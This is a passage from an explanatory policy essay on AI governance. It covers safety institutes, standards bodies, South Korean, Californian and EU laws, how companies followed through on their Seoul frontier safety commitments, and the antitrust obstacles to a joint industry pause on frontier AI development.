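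Companies have given the American institute access to their models anyway. *Google, Microsoft and xAI Agree to Share Early AI Models With U.S* describes a May 2026 deal for the three companies to provide models before release, with some safeguards switched off so that officials could test for dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part. The companies may have had motives besides goodwill, since the institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend a new model within days of its release.

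Institutes also depend on governments for money. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* gives Canada's budget as 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that such institutes have spread to more countries, which makes the network less dependent on any one budget. But most frontier developers are American, so losing the American institute would do far more damage than losing any other.

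### Technical standards

Elections affect standards bodies less because engineers, companies and national standards organisations do most of the work. Britain's AI Standards Hub, which Kerry and colleagues cite, listed 254 AI standards in force or in preparation in early 2025. The most productive committee, run jointly by two international standards organisations, had members from 59 countries, including the United States and China. One of its standards, ISO/IEC 42001, lets an outside auditor certify how a company manages its AI systems, but the audit doesn't check whether a particular model is dangerous.

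Kerry and colleagues point to the internet as proof that technical bodies can govern across borders with little government involvement. But everyone has an interest in following internet protocols, because a computer that ignores them can't connect. AI safety standards lack this built-in incentive, since a developer may save money and release its model sooner by ignoring them. Someone else, usually a large customer or a regulator, therefore has to give developers a reason to comply.

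The EU relied on standards in this way, then postponed its rules on high-risk AI partly because the standards were late. Moving work to a technical committee may avoid a political dispute, but the committee can cause delays of its own.

### Middle powers

South Korea shows that a middle power can act during severe political dysfunction. Its parties were bitterly divided in December 2024, but not over AI. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act that month, less than four weeks after the president declared martial law and less than two weeks after it impeached him.

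The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and also applies outside South Korea, as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check compliance before launching a product there, especially if it involves generative AI or a large advanced model. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the penalty is unlikely to change a frontier developer's training plans.

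Middle powers acting together could demand more. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use. Their governments could block supplies to developers that rejected a limit. So far, the Dutch government has mainly used its export controls against China, alongside the United States. Using them against American companies would invite retaliation. Such a coalition would also depend on several governments keeping their promises, so the same doubts about reliability would apply to them.

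### Laws that spread from California and Europe

A developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many places, so a safety assessment required by California or the EU may also benefit customers elsewhere. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign commit to defining measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

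California was free to act because Congress had failed to agree on a ban on state AI laws almost three months before the bill became law.

These laws show signs of working. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme AI risks, found that five leading developers published or updated fuller safety plans as American and European deadlines approached. However, some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic now keeps separate documents for legal compliance and for its voluntary policy, so it can change the voluntary policy without affecting the compliance document.

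California's law lets companies write their own plans, and a company may weaken its plan if it publishes a reason. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If breaking the plan let a company release a model early and earn an extra $100 million, a $1 million fine would equal 1 percent of that gain.

Regional laws also have less influence over a developer that earns little in the region or lets anyone download its models. Developers based in the region are not necessarily cautious either. The French company Mistral ranked last of the nine developers in the institute's index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's reply that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. California cannot extend its rules to China by agreement, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties.

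### What companies did after Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks, policies for assessing and reducing severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the company's own thresholds.

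By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organisation that tests AI models. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a policy for AI on its own devices. The remaining six, including all three Chinese signatories, had published nothing that METR counted.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which topics each of the 12 frameworks covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same 12 on 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

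| Promise made at Seoul | What companies had done by late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 12 of 20 had done so |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | 9 of the 12 frameworks had thresholds for dangerous abilities, but no company scored as much as 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept |
| Explain how they would respond | All 12 described safeguards for released models |
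| Stop if safeguards were not enough | 8 of the 12 gave conditions for halting development, and 9 gave conditions for halting release |

Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could have done much better by copying their rivals. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like a pause, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. The scores cover only what companies wrote, so they don't show whether companies followed their frameworks.

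### Why the strongest promises weakened

The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. The experts who graded the companies called this moving the goalposts. Several of these experts already had strong concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios, but the changes are visible in the companies' own documents.

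Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. In February 2026 the company separated the steps it would take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) says it made the change because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet some of the highest requirements alone. Protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, for instance, would probably require help from national security agencies.

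GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic also argues some commitments make sense only if rivals match them, since a cautious company might otherwise fall behind. Governments face the same dilemma. Companies don't face elections, but competition still led them to weaken their promises within two years of the Seoul summit.

### The antitrust problem

If companies cannot slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together, but that may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause might fall into this second group, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce.

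Felstead considers a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work and notifies its rivals, who then pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, it faces little legal risk but has little assurance that the others will stop. Binding promises, inspections and penalties would make the pause more dependable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

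Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei publicly called for an AI slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI expressed support the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued all four companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that slower progress would give customers less for their money. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, while OpenAI's Altman said companies need not wait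 for one.

Fear of such cases may limit even modest cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones already on the market, and Lawfare suggests that legal worries may explain why. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, testified that members had discussed how to detect rivals copying their models but not how to stop them, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves companies more room than this debate suggests.

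The government could clarify antitrust law. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by a business lobby, opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. Guidance would not stop customers or state governments from suing. A bipartisan bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would go further by protecting joint delays that address certain severe risks. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department first and be able to prove they acted in good faith. The Just Security article supports the bill, which its authors helped to shape.

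Others suspect the companies' motives, since a joint slowdown could protect the leading firms from competition. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks.

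Felstead points out that a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. But Congress would have to pass either that law or an antitrust exemption, and a company agreement was supposed to avoid the need for Congress to act. An American exemption also would not protect companies from competition authorities in Europe or China.

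### Do these routes help or delay a treaty?

Some laws build on policies that companies first adopted voluntarily. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. California, New York and the EU later made such frameworks part of their rules. If testing institutes agree on how to measure a dangerous ability, diplomats also won't have to negotiate that. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found the test results too ambiguous for that.

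These routes could also reduce the pressure for a treaty by letting a government claim that someone is already dealing with the problem. An American executive order in 2026 asked for only a voluntary 30-day review of new frontier models before release. Officials who oppose binding rules can cite such a review as an alternative, even though companies may refuse it. It is hard to know how often this happens, because nobody can observe the laws that governments would otherwise have passed.

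Because voluntary promises have limits, some companies have asked for more government involvement. Fortune reports that AI developers want neutral, government-backed checks that hold every company to the same rules at once. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading developers have offered to pause only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop under the same verifiable terms. American companies cannot inspect a Chinese rival's data centres without Beijing's permission, or stop a new competitor from starting up while they pause.
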